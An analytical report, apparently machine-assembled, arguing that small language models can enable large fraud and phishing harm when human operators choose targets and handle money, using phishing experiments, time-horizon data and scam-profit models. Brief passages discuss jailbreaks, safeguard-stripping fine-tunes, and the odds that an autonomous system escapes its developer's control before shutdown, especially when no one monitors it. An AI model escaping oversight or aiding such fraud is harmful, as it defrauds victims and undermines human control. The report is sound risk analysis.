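# Why modest model competence can suffice for large harm in adversarial human hands

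## The claim and the terms it uses

In *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026) tested phishing (deceptive messages that try to get people to click a link or give up a password) on 7,741 employees of a German university. Language models with only 3 to 14 billion parameters wrote the personalised emails. About one in ten people who received those emails clicked, compared with about one in twenty-five who received a generic message.

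The experiment is an instance of a more general claim about artificial intelligence, that for some harms a model needs little ability because a person supplies the rest. The person picks the goal and the victims, decides what the model should write, notices when the output is nonsense, and owns the bank account that receives the money. The model only has to do one part of the work, cheaply and passably.

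"Some" here refers to harms like fraud, surveillance and covert propaganda, where much of the work is reading and writing. The claim does not extend to every crime. A novice who wants a biological weapon, for instance, still has to obtain equipment and regulated materials and do difficult laboratory work, even with a small model's help.

### Misuse, autonomy and uplift

Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with the help of an AI system. Autonomy risk is harm from an AI system that pursues a harmful course of action without a person directing it. The difference is where the harmful course of action comes from, not how many steps the system carries out unattended. It is still misuse if a fraudster sets a program to phone a thousand pensioners overnight and leaves it unattended.

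The extreme form of autonomy risk is loss of control, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with regaining control extremely costly or impossible. The report is a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by over 30 countries and several international organisations. It also describes a case in which someone deliberately directs a system to undermine human control, which begins as misuse but might become loss of control. Ordinary malfunctions, such as a chatbot giving bad medical advice, are neither misuse nor autonomy risk.

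Uplift is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the best tools available without it. If an old phishing template gets as many clicks as a model's fluent email, the uplift in clicks is zero. Uplift therefore depends on the baseline. Studies often compare people who have a model with people who have only the internet, which is reasonable for a first look but overstates uplift wherever criminals already have better tools.

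A related problem arises when the baseline includes models that are already public, such as last year's. Each new release may then add only a little risk and look acceptable, while the total risk keeps growing. Bengio and colleagues warn about this kind of accumulation.

A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, but readers easily forget the date. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini Ultra as examples of frontier systems. By December 2026 all three are old, so a finding about "frontier AI" from that period is now a finding about fairly weak AI.

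An open-weight model is one whose weights (the numbers it learns in training, also called parameters) anyone can download and run on their own computers. Its developer cannot recall it. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and account bans meant to stop misuse. Only the refusals are part of the model, while the other three depend on a company controlling access to it. A user who runs a downloaded copy therefore avoids those three, and can often train the refusals away too.

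### Two meanings of "threshold"

People who discuss AI risk talk constantly about thresholds, and they mean at least two things by the word.

In this report, a capability threshold is the level of model ability at which a given kind of harm becomes practical. It is a fact about the world, though usually an imprecise one. For example, someone could find out by experiment how good a model has to be before it can keep up a convincing chat with a fraud victim.

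A severity threshold is the size of harm above which a developer or a rule requires action. No experiment can determine where to set it, because that depends on how much harm people will tolerate. Other industries have written limits, which usually combine severity with likelihood. Koessler and colleagues cite American aviation rules, under which a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. For AI, they suggest requiring that the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause a given amount of economic damage not rise by more than a given number of percentage points.

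The confusion comes partly from the vocabulary. In policy writing, "capability threshold" often means a level of ability, chosen by a company, above which it considers a model too risky without further precautions. Koessler and colleagues say that the company, or preferably a regulator, should first decide how much risk is tolerable. Analysts should then trace the paths by which a model could lead to harm and estimate the level of ability at which the risk would exceed that limit. Reaching that level triggers extra safety measures. They recommend relying mainly on such triggers for now because direct estimates of AI risk are still so unreliable. The resulting threshold is expressed as a level of ability, but it also depends on a judgement about severity.

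A model described as "below the dangerous capability threshold" can still be useful to criminals. If the threshold is for biological weapons, a model can fall below it and still be capable enough for fraud, as models have been for years. Conversely, showing that a model on a home computer can write scam messages isn't enough to conclude that governments must restrict all such models. That conclusion also depends on how much harm the messages do and how much harm is too much.

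"Large harm" here includes harm that is large only in total. If a scam cost 100,000 people $1,000 each, the total would be $100 million, the same as a single $100 million theft, but a rule applied to one incident at a time might never catch it. This matters in practice because most companies' safety frameworks concentrate on weapons of mass harm, advanced cyberattacks and autonomous behaviour.

### How weak is "modest"?

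Three measures are useful, and they do not always agree.

The simplest measure is parameter count. The phishing study used a 3-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 and 14-billion-parameter versions of DeepSeek-R1 and Phi-4. In this report, models of up to roughly 15 billion parameters count as small. The cut-off is arbitrary, but most models in the relevant studies are well above or below it.

Hardware requirements are a better guide to who can use a model. Czybik and colleagues ran theirs on a single data-centre graphics card, at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Some models need even less hardware. *It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients*, a 2026 study of AI agents that operate phones, included two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters that fit on one gaming card. By contrast, developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

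A model also counts as modest by age if it was at least a year behind the frontier by December 2026. DeepSeek released R1 nearly two years before that, in January 2025. One common measure of progress since then is the length of software task that a model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a human. Bengio and colleagues put that length at 2.5 hours in 2025, doubling about every seven months. From mid-2025, that trend gives more than ten hours by December 2026, so the strongest models now manage tasks that take a person a full working day.

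A model can be modest because of its age without being small. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024, is an example, but it runs on OpenAI's computers, so OpenAI can close a criminal's account. A small open-weight model may be worse at everything and still suit the criminal better, because the criminal can run it without an account.

A small model can still be good at one narrow job after post-training, the further training that shapes a finished base model. Czybik's team fine-tuned Phi-4 on sample emails from GPT-4o before using it to write their own emails, so some of its competence came from a stronger model.

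### Three claims in one

The claim at the top of this section bundles together three statements that could be true or false separately:

1. Weak models help attackers.
2. The help turns into harm.
3. The ability needed for this misuse lies below the ability needed for dangerous autonomous action.

Attackers could find weak models useful and still steal no more than before, if something other than writing limits how much they can steal. And even if criminals could do real damage with weak models, we couldn't infer from that how much ability a machine needs to be dangerous by itself.

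Attackers can get AI tools fairly easily. Bengio and colleagues report that many tools for producing fake text, voices, images and video are free or cheap, require no technical expertise and allow anonymous use. The output is often convincing. In one study they cite, people mistook GPT-4o's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. In another, listeners mistook cloned voices for the real speaker in 80% of cases. Fakes that combine video, audio and text seem easier to spot. These studies tested whether people recognised AI-generated content, but a scam also requires the victim to pay.

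*A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (2026) provides evidence against the claim. It describes tests, designed with police and policy experts, of how much language models would help with romance scams, impersonation of chief executives and identity theft. The models gave very little information that could be acted on unless the testers used advanced jailbreaks (prompts that get around safeguards). Testers got more from the models by splitting a request into innocent-looking questions than by asking openly. The most useful answers came from two open-weight models that had been fine-tuned to remove the safeguards.

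That seriously weakens the idea that a chatbot can tutor people in crime. It weakens the overall claim less, because the tests measured information, and a working fraudster presumably already knows how fraud works. He is short of time, and a model that teaches him nothing can still write three thousand emails for him. The result for the two unguarded models also suggests that safeguards, rather than lack of ability, caused part of the shortfall. Still, the findings narrow the claim, because the case for uplift in fraud has to rest mainly on saved labour.

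The evidence on whether this help turns into harm is thin. In documented cases, executives have authorised transfers of millions to fraudsters, and ordinary people have sent smaller sums to impostors posing as loved ones. Criminals have used imitated voices to authorise bank transfers and to trick system administrators into handing over login details. An incident database run by the OECD shows a significant increase since 2021 in monthly reports involving AI-generated content. But Bengio and colleagues say that nobody has systematic data on how often these crimes happen or how much they cost. Victims are embarrassed and keep quiet. The rise in reports could reflect more crime, more journalists looking for it, or both.

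They do judge that AI has very likely contributed to the recent increase in phishing and deepfakes, because AI systems are clearly able to do the work and several sources describe attackers using them. They also quote an industry report that identity-based attacks rose by 32% in the first half of 2025. The inference is sensible, but it rests on AI's capability and reported use, and they don't estimate how much money people lost because attackers used AI.

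The gap between help and harm is wider still for manipulation, which Bengio and colleagues define as influencing people without their full awareness. In experiments, AI systems often persuade at least as well as non-expert humans. In one study with 8,221 participants, AI-written propaganda shifted agreement by 21.2 percentage points, and real covert propaganda written by humans shifted it by 23. But outside the laboratory, AI companies that investigated influence operations using their models found little sign that people had shared the material widely, and only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated. One likely reason is that distributing a message often costs more than writing it, in which case a model that writes propaganda for almost nothing reduces only the smaller expense.

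Misuse may require less ability from a model than dangerous autonomy does. Bengio and colleagues list abilities relevant to loss of control, including long-term planning, deception, evading oversight, persuasion, and making and maintaining copies of the system. A system would have to combine several of these over long periods in the real world, which they judged to be beyond the systems they reviewed. Their evidence stops before December 2025, so that judgement may not hold for the strongest models a year later, but the length of the list is still relevant to the comparison with misuse. A fraudster might need only modest persuasive ability from a model, since he can do the planning himself.

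*It Lied to a Doctor to Buy Poison Ingredients* (2026) tested whether agents could carry out harmful errands on a phone, and found that small specialised models succeeded about as often as commercial ones. The 7-billion-parameter model took 44 seconds per task and the 8-billion one took 58, both faster than the human baseline. Models counted as "capable" if they succeeded on more than 27% of a strict test, but a commercial model that scored 27.1% on that test succeeded about 78% of the time on an actual device.

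So a model does not need to be large to act unattended, at least for a minute. This is still misuse by the definitions above, because a person chose the task. But whether a machine acts by itself is then a poor test for the kind of danger that requires a more capable model. Continuing for weeks, recovering from setbacks, and getting past people who are trying to stop it might still require much more ability.

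The third statement is about order, not dates. It could still be true if the strongest models of December 2026 had every ability on that list, since much weaker models would have been useful to criminals first. Evidence against it would have to be a model that did serious damage with nobody directing it, despite being too weak to be worth a fraudster's time.

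## What the human operator supplies, and why acting alone takes more competence

Suppose a man steals from small firms by emailing their bookkeepers fake invoices that appear to come from a regular supplier. The scheme has seven steps, and a weak language model can do much of the work in three of them.

| Step | What the person does | What the model does |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a goal | Decides to steal, and to do it with fake invoices | Nothing |
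| Pick targets | Decides what kind of firm is worth trying | Sorts a long list of firms and pulls out names and suppliers |
| Produce material | Reads a few samples | Writes the emails and the replies |
| Notice failures | Sees that nobody answers, or that the emails name the wrong supplier | Very little |
| Adapt | Changes the story, the targets or the tool | Rewrites the emails to order |
| Collect the gain | Controls the bank account and moves the money on | Nothing |
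| Avoid capture | Hides his identity and stops when the bank gets suspicious | Nothing |

If the operator writes to 3,000 firms, the model's tasks account for most of the hours. His own tasks take far less time, but he can't skip any of them. Some of them don't depend on intelligence. For example, a bank account needs an account holder, and without one even a very clever program has nowhere to put the money.

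Criminals divided up their work like this long before they had language models. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how cybercrime has become a service industry since the 2000s. Some groups specialise in breaking into systems, others rent out networks of hijacked computers, and low-paid staff with almost no technical skill operate some of the tools. Scam compounds also divide up their work. A model that does one job passably can be added to such a business without anyone redesigning the business.

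### What people have used models for

*Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024) covers 191 cases from media reports published between January 2023 and March 2024. In nearly nine out of ten, people exploited the tools' ordinary capabilities, such as imitating a voice or producing text in bulk. The remaining cases were attacks on AI systems, mostly by researchers looking for weaknesses. Most of the misuse required minimal technical expertise. Impersonating a real person was the most common tactic, and the most common aims were swaying public opinion (27%), making money from products and services (21%) and fraud (18%).

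In one fraud, scammers used AI to imitate several of a finance worker's colleagues on a video call, and the worker transferred $25 million. The AI supplied the faces and voices. People presumably chose the company, found an employee who could make payments, set up the call and had accounts ready for the money.

These cases are dated, since all of them predate GPT-4o. The collection is also biased, because journalists don't hear about most frauds and Marchal and colleagues counted only cases with a discernible human actor. An AI system causing harm by itself could not have appeared in their data.

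Anyone repeating the count could use the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports that held 1,366 distinct incidents by March 2026, according to *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). But most entries contain only basic details, and few are labeled by type of harm or technical cause.

Hughes and colleagues searched a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals had adopted AI mainly for bulk work they had already partly automated, such as running fake social media accounts, gaming search engines and writing the opening messages of scams. AI had done little to help beginners overcome their lack of skill. Beginners got more use out of ready-made scripts than AI coding tools, while people who could already program used chatbots to check for errors and look things up.

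That fits the table fairly well, because the model does the high-volume work and the person supplies the know-how. It also counts against the claim that weak models have transformed crime, since Hughes and colleagues found little disruption overall. However, their evidence covers early adoption in the ordinary criminal underground and leaves out organised crime groups and states. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that criminal groups and state-associated attackers actively use general-purpose AI in their cyber operations.

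### Chains and batches

A chain, as used here, is a project in which all *n* steps must succeed and each succeeds with probability *p*, however the others went. The whole project then succeeds with probability *p*^*n*. At 95% per step, that is 36% for 20 steps and 0.6% for 100.

Now suppose that someone makes a batch of *N* independent attempts, each with probability *p* of success, and needs only one to work. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, a batch of 3,000 has a 95% chance of at least one success and produces three on average.

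The invoice fraud involves both a chain of dependent steps and a batch of separate jobs. The man handles the chain himself by opening the account, inventing the story and covering his tracks. He leaves the model 3,000 short jobs, and if it botches an email, he loses only one bookkeeper as a target. (Whether three victims would cover the cost of the whole effort depends on the cost per attempt.) A system attempting the same fraud without a human operator would also have to complete the chain, where one mistake could ruin every later step.

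A person can also make a long chain of steps more likely to succeed by checking the results. If someone inspects every step of the 100-step project at 95% per step, and orders one retry whenever the result is bad, each step fails only if the model gets it wrong twice. That happens 0.25% of the time, so the chance of finishing rises from 0.6% to 78%. With unlimited retries, even a model that gets each step right only 60% of the time would finish 100 steps in about 167 tries. A person can therefore get a lot out of a mediocre model, provided that he can recognise a bad result and that a bad result does no lasting damage.

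A human operator can help by cutting the work into pieces. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, 100 arithmetic problems in which each answer feeds into the next. Each problem had a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and the model attempted each version eight times. It got those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs, but in only 573 of 800 long ones. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, did 31.5 percentage points worse on the same 48 steps when they were part of a 96-step problem. Longer lists of numbers in the prompt seemed to cause most of the drop. Arithmetic is very different from fraud, but an operator who hands over one piece at a time, with only the information that piece requires, plausibly gets better work out of the same model.

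The weak point in both formulas is the assumption that repeated attempts are independent. In tests on software tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Asking again doesn't help with tasks the model always fails. The man with the invoices can at least reword the request or try a different model.

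Batches have the same problem. Suppose a spam filter has an even chance of blocking the entire campaign, and if it doesn't, each email has a 0.2% chance of working. The average is still three victims, but the chance of getting any drops from 95% to about 50%.

### How long a task can a model manage?

The GPT-5 result comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays experts to do most of the tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve of success against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50%.

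The time horizon measures task difficulty, though people often misread it as the length of time a model can work unattended. Models usually finish the tasks several times faster than humans do. The tasks are mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with clear criteria for success, so the horizon for running a fraud could be quite different.

METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, not as a 1,000-hour task. By the same reasoning, writing 3,000 scam emails is a task of a few minutes done 3,000 times, so a model with a very short time horizon can do it.

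The difficulty of a task for AI rises unevenly with its length. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Progressing from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier than progressing from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. If fraud resembles software in this respect, a model that can write the email may be close to being able to research the firm too, but much further from being able to run the whole operation.

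The strongest models have been making that jump quickly. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later, in February 2026. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that prediction was much too conservative.

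The exact figures are too uncertain to rely on heavily. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours. METR (2026) timed humans on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026) calculates in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, though the doubling time would hardly change.

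METR published a new evaluation in November 2026, with longer and more open-ended tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their title that AI R&D-relevant model capabilities "are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to ...". As a rough guide, a 12-hour horizon would grow over ten months to 32 hours by December 2026 if horizons double every seven months, and to 68 hours if they double every four.

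### From half the time to nearly always

A 50% success rate is fine for a person who can discard the failures, but poor for a system that has to get everything right unsupervised. It therefore matters how fast a model's time horizon, the length of tasks it can complete at a given success rate, shrinks as the required success rate rises.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that a model has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, measured by the time a human would take. Its success rate would then fall exponentially as tasks get longer, and its 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be its half-life. Doubling the length of a task would square the chance of success, so a model with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work.

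The horizon for any other success rate *q* is the 50% horizon multiplied by ln(*q*)/ln(0.5), so the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the 50% horizon. By this formula, Opus 4.6 has a horizon of 12 hours for someone who can tolerate failure half the time, but only about ten minutes for someone who needs 99% success.

In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), Ord dropped his earlier view that the failure rate is constant and accepted a newer analysis in which failures become rarer as a task goes on. On a task four times as long as its 50% horizon, a model would then succeed about 20% of the time, instead of the 6% implied by a constant rate. But high reliability becomes even harder to reach. With the typical value that Ord reports for the shape of the curve, the 99% horizon is only about 1/1,200 of the 50% horizon, or well under a minute for Opus 4.6. Another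 curve that fits the data slightly better gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long, and Ord concludes that nobody really knows the figure. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short.

Zhao has since shown that the failure rate may only appear to decline. If some tasks are nearly impossible for a model and others are easy, most failures occur on short tasks or early in long ones, and the average failure rate seems to fall even if it is constant within each task. METR's curve of success against task length does not show which explanation is correct. The exact ratio is therefore uncertain, but on all of these curves, the tasks a model can complete with 99% reliability are far shorter than those it can complete with 50% reliability.

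### Is the gap closing?

The argument so far depends on success rates that are rising. A model that succeeds at each step 95% of the time has a 0.6% chance of completing 100 steps. At 99% per step the chance is 37%, and at 99.9% it is 90%. An improvement that is barely noticeable in a single email can therefore make a long project likely to succeed when it was previously very unlikely to.

An autonomous system can also do much of what the person does, such as testing its own work and retrying what fails. In the 100-step example with one retry, a model working alone finishes 7% of the time if it catches half of its mistakes and 48% of the time if it catches nine in ten. METR's horizons already include some of this self-correction, since the agents can test and fix their code as they go. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes the same shift more generally, as developers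 now use model outputs as plans and actions as well as content.

A project is a batch if failures do little to set it back and one success is enough, which can be true with or without a human in charge. An AI system can run thousands of copies of itself, and if its goal is to defraud somebody or to find one badly protected computer, one success may be enough. It can hire or deceive people to do what it can't do itself, including opening a bank account.

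Failure may be worse for an autonomous system, though. When a bookkeeper ignores an email, the fraudster loses almost nothing. A system trying to escape its developer's control might get one clumsy attempt before somebody switches it off. Suppose each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success and a 1% chance of permanent shutdown. Even with unlimited attempts, the system would have only about a 9% chance of succeeding before somebody shuts it down. This protection depends on somebody watching, so it largely disappears for a copy running on a computer that nobody monitors.

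Even 9% is worrying if the harm is large enough. A fraudster's tool has to work often enough to be worth his time, but a system acting alone can be dangerous without being reliable. If thousands of companies ran such systems, a small chance in each would add up, as with the emails. The arithmetic of chains shows that acting alone takes more ability for the same chance of success, but not how small that chance has to be before people can stop worrying.

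Some evidence suggests that the gap is wider than the time horizons indicate. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in the November evaluation were weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Much of what the person contributes in the table is judgement, since he chooses the goal and notices that the plan isn't working. But designing a good evaluation is expert research work, unlike deciding which firms to send fake invoices to, so the finding applies less to petty crime than to ambitious projects.

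*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data on how AI performs in real work at OpenAI and Google. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as those at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. This large gap makes sense given how tidy METR's tasks are. Still, a factor of 33 is only about five doublings, which would take about three years at seven months per doubling and less than two years at four months.

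The same calculation applies to reliability. If the failure rate is constant and horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon reaches a given length about four years after the 50% horizon does. If they double every four months, as Newsroom America reports, the delay is about two years. The best model in early 2025 had a 50% horizon of about an hour, so on the faster schedule some model would do hour-long tasks with 99% reliability in early 2027. With the declining failure rate, the delay would be about three and a half years on the faster schedule and six on the slower one.

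The objection is largely right about the strongest models. Models seem to become useful to a criminal some years before they can act competently on their own, and part of that time has already passed. The ability to help still comes first, because running a whole invoice fraud includes writing the emails, and many models can write the emails but can't do the rest.

Criminals would benefit from such a model too. Hughes and colleagues call one possible future the "Stand-Alone Complex", in which one person buys a whole criminal gang as a software package. That person would choose the goal and leave almost everything else in the table to the software. This would still be misuse, but the model would need nearly as much ability as it would to act without any person.

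## Why low success rates pay when attempts are cheap

Suppose the invoice fraudster's 3,000 emails bring him three victims, each victim pays $136, and each email costs five cents in computing and sending. He takes in $408 and spends $150, leaving $258. If he also puts one minute of work into each email, he earns that $258 for 50 hours of work, or about $5 an hour, a very low wage in a rich country. If the emails are written and sent automatically, he earns the same $258 without doing that work.

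An attacker who only wants money should therefore send an email when

chance of a click × conversion rate × payoff > cost of labour + cost of computing

The conversion rate is the share of clicks that end in money for the attacker. A model's mistakes reduce the attacker's expected income in proportion and do no other damage. *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2025) points out that if 10% of attempts fail because the model made something up, the attacker loses only 10% of the value.

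### What an automated email earns

Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, put numbers on this decision for spear phishing, which means deceptive messages tailored to one recipient. They took the click rates from their own experiment, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, wrote the emails. Their model comes down to

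profit per email = *pqm* − (*wt* + *C*)

where *p* is the chance of a click, *q* the conversion rate, *m* the payoff, *w* the hourly wage the attacker could earn elsewhere, *t* the hours he spends on the email, and *C* the cost of computing and sending.

The paper gives the cost as *wt* − *C*, which would mean paying for computing makes an attack cheaper. The sign error is only in the formula, because the published results match *wt* + *C*.

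In the medium case, 53.8% of recipients click, 2.35% of clicks lead to money, and each success brings in $136. An automated email therefore earns 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136 = $1.72 on average. Each email takes one minute of labour, which costs 58 cents at the average American wage of $34.55 an hour, and computing and sending cost another five cents. That leaves $1.09 per email, or about $66 an hour on top of the wage.

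Human experts got clicks just as often (54.2%), so each of their emails earns $1.73. But Heiding and colleagues count 30 minutes of labor per email, which costs more than $17. The experts end up about $31 an hour worse off than in an ordinary job.

In another group, a person checked and corrected the AI's emails. The click rate rose slightly to 56%, but the profit fell to about $7 an hour, because the checker's time is expensive and a bad email costs almost nothing. Checking is more valuable when one mistake can ruin a long project.

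The calculations below use the same figures, with the medium conversion rate, to find how good an email has to be and how much a victim has to be worth for the attacker to break even. The lower wage, $5.47 an hour, is the Russian average, which Heiding and colleagues chose because more spam comes from Russia than from any other country.

| Who writes the email | Cost per email | Click rate needed if a victim pays $136 | Payoff needed if about 54% click |
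|---|---|---|---|
| Human expert, 30 minutes at $34.55 an hour | $17.29 | Impossible | $1,357 |
| Human expert, 30 minutes at $5.47 an hour | $2.75 | 86% | $216 |
| AI, one minute at $34.55 an hour | $0.63 | 20% | $50 |
| AI, one minute at $5.47 an hour | $0.14 | 4.4% | $11 |
| AI, no labour | $0.05 | 1.6% | $4 |

### Putting in a weaker model

The small models that Czybik and colleagues tested got clicks from about 10% of recipients. At that rate, an email earns 32 cents on average. An attacker who could otherwise earn the American wage falls short of it by 31 cents per email, or about $18 an hour. An attacker who could otherwise earn only $5.47 an hour beats that wage by 18 cents per email, or about $11 an hour. If the scheme needs no labour, it makes 27 cents per email wherever the attacker lives.

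Phishing without human labour is realistic. Heiding and colleagues count one minute of labour for each automated email, but they also describe the process as needing no human time. So a weak model's low click rate matters less than whether someone has to supervise it.

Heiding and colleagues estimate that building the system takes 260 hours at $62 an hour, an upfront cost of $16,120. At the Russian wage, the attacker recovers this after emailing 2,859 people if the conversion rate is high (7.9%), 10,213 if it is medium, and 54,123 if it is low (0.6%). With a 10% click rate and medium conversion, the attacker would need to email about 90,000 people, more than ten times as many as Czybik and colleagues did.

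A journal version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (2026), repeats the sign error but lowers the foreign wage to $2.25, a global average. The break-even audience hardly changes at high conversion (2,832 people) or medium conversion (9,878), and falls to 45,860 at low conversion. The developer's wage matters much more. It is odd to pay the operator a Russian wage and the developer an American one. If both earned $5.47 an hour, the original medium-conversion case would break even at about 900 people.

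### Where the figures are weak

The comparison is unfair to the human experts. In the experiment, they wrote a single email and sent it to everyone in their group of about 25. At the American wage, half an hour of work spread over 25 people costs 69 cents per person, and the expert makes about $52 an hour above that wage, which is not far below the AI's $66.

Heiding and colleagues also count 15 minutes of labour for each copy of the generic email they used as a control, though real spammers don't retype each copy. If a copy costs only the one cent the paper allows for sending it, it earns 36 cents after costs, compared with $1.67 for an AI email that takes no labour. The AI's advantage is then nearly fivefold, which is still large but far below the "up to 50 times" in the paper's abstract. With the click rates from the German study, about 10% for personalised emails and 4% for generic ones,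 the advantage is a little more than twofold.

However, one email about a research project can suit 25 people at a university but would probably fail with a random sample of the public. Spam filters also blocked several of the generic emails the team tested before the experiment, but none of the AI-written ones.

The conversion rates are guesses, because Heiding and colleagues found no credible figures for phishing and borrowed rates from marketing, where real estate converts worst and food and drink best. Phishing victims might convert more often, since they have already fallen for one lie, or less often, since some will notice the fraud after clicking. The difference can decide whether phishing is profitable. At the low rate, even a scheme using AI emails with a 54% click rate earns about $11 an hour less than the American wage.

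The $136 payoff comes from industry estimates, and the model assumes that it doesn't depend on who clicks. If the people who are easiest to fool have the least money, multiplying the average click rate by the average payoff overstates the profit.

The model also omits labour after the click and the cost of moving the stolen money. In the medium case at the American wage, the profit is about $86 per victim, so there is no profit if collecting from each victim takes more than two and a half hours.

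Finally, the profit model leaves out how people would react. If phishing paid $66 an hour more than the average job, other people would take it up and go after the same victims, and companies would buy better filters. The journal version puts the cost of screening 1,000 emails with a strong 2025 language model at roughly $3 to $9, and cites an estimate that about 1% of emails are phishing. A company would then spend 34 to 89 cents for every phishing email it received, which is less than the $1.72 the attacker earns from each one in the medium case. Heiding and colleagues warn that the large profits may not last.

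### Why scammers tell implausible stories

In many scams, sending the first email takes little effort, and most of the work is writing back to everyone who answers. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, used this to explain why scammers kept mentioning Nigeria after "Nigerian scam" had become a standing joke. On one website that collects scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria as the source of the promised money. Since the scammers were making up the story, they could easily have named a different country.

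Herley argues that an absurd story helps the scammer by putting off people who would reply but never pay. Most people who answer a plausible email realise it is a scam before they send any money, but by then each has taken up hours of the scammer's time. The absurd story also puts off some people who would have paid, but the few who do reply are much more likely to send money.

Suppose a share *d* of the population would pay, each payer brings a net gain *G*, and corresponding with someone who doesn't pay costs *C*. Then corresponding with everybody is profitable only if

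*d* > *C* / (*G* + *C*)

If a correspondence costs $20 of the scammer's time and a victim sends $2,000, the scammer profits only if more than one person in 100 pays. If the correspondence costs 20 cents, that threshold falls to one in 10,000.

When few people would pay, a scammer has to be choosy about whom he approaches, so he misses many of those who would. Herley gives the example of a scammer who can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time and gains nine times as much from a success as he loses on a failure. If 10% of people would pay, his most profitable strategy reaches 82% of those payers. If only 1% would pay, it reaches 34% of them. A tenfold drop in the number of potential payers therefore cuts the number of victims by a factor of 24.

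Cheaper conversations have the opposite effect. In the second case, Herley's formula implies that if a conversation cost a tenth as much, the attacker should approach about 80% of potential victims, up from 34%. He would also approach about 17% of everybody else, up from 1.3%, and so bother many more people who would never pay.

In *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams*, Schneier and Raghavan (2023) predicted that language models would let a scammer with a laptop run hundreds or thousands of conversations at once and use subtler stories that fool more people. They had no measurements to support the forecast, but the reasoning is sound as far as it goes. The scam doesn't require a brilliant model, because a clumsy conversation loses only one prospect and the next conversation costs a few cents. The scammer may still want to screen people before he spends his own time on collecting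 the payment, but the model can do this too, by talking to everybody and passing on the ones who seem ready to pay.

Cheap automated conversation also weakens a defence Herley suggested, which was to plant decoys who look like promising victims but never pay. *Victim as a Service* (2025) describes CHATTERBOX, a prototype in which language models play the victim and keep text-message scammers talking, mainly so that researchers can study the scams. Such a decoy could waste a human scammer's whole afternoon, but if the scammer is also a program, the conversation wastes only a little computing on both sides.

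### Smaller and poorer targets

Before language models, attackers who put effort into each victim had to pick people who were visibly rich, as Herley argued in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010). In *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (2014), Herley counted spear phishing among the attacks that do not scale, because its cost grows in proportion to the number of targets. The cost of automated spear phishing still grows this way, but at five cents per email it is too low to protect anyone.

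As the last column of the table shows, a human expert on an American wage needs to take $1,357 from each victim to make the fraud worthwhile, while an AI system that runs unattended needs only $4. People who were safe because defrauding them wasn't worth half an hour of a skilled fraudster's time lose that protection.

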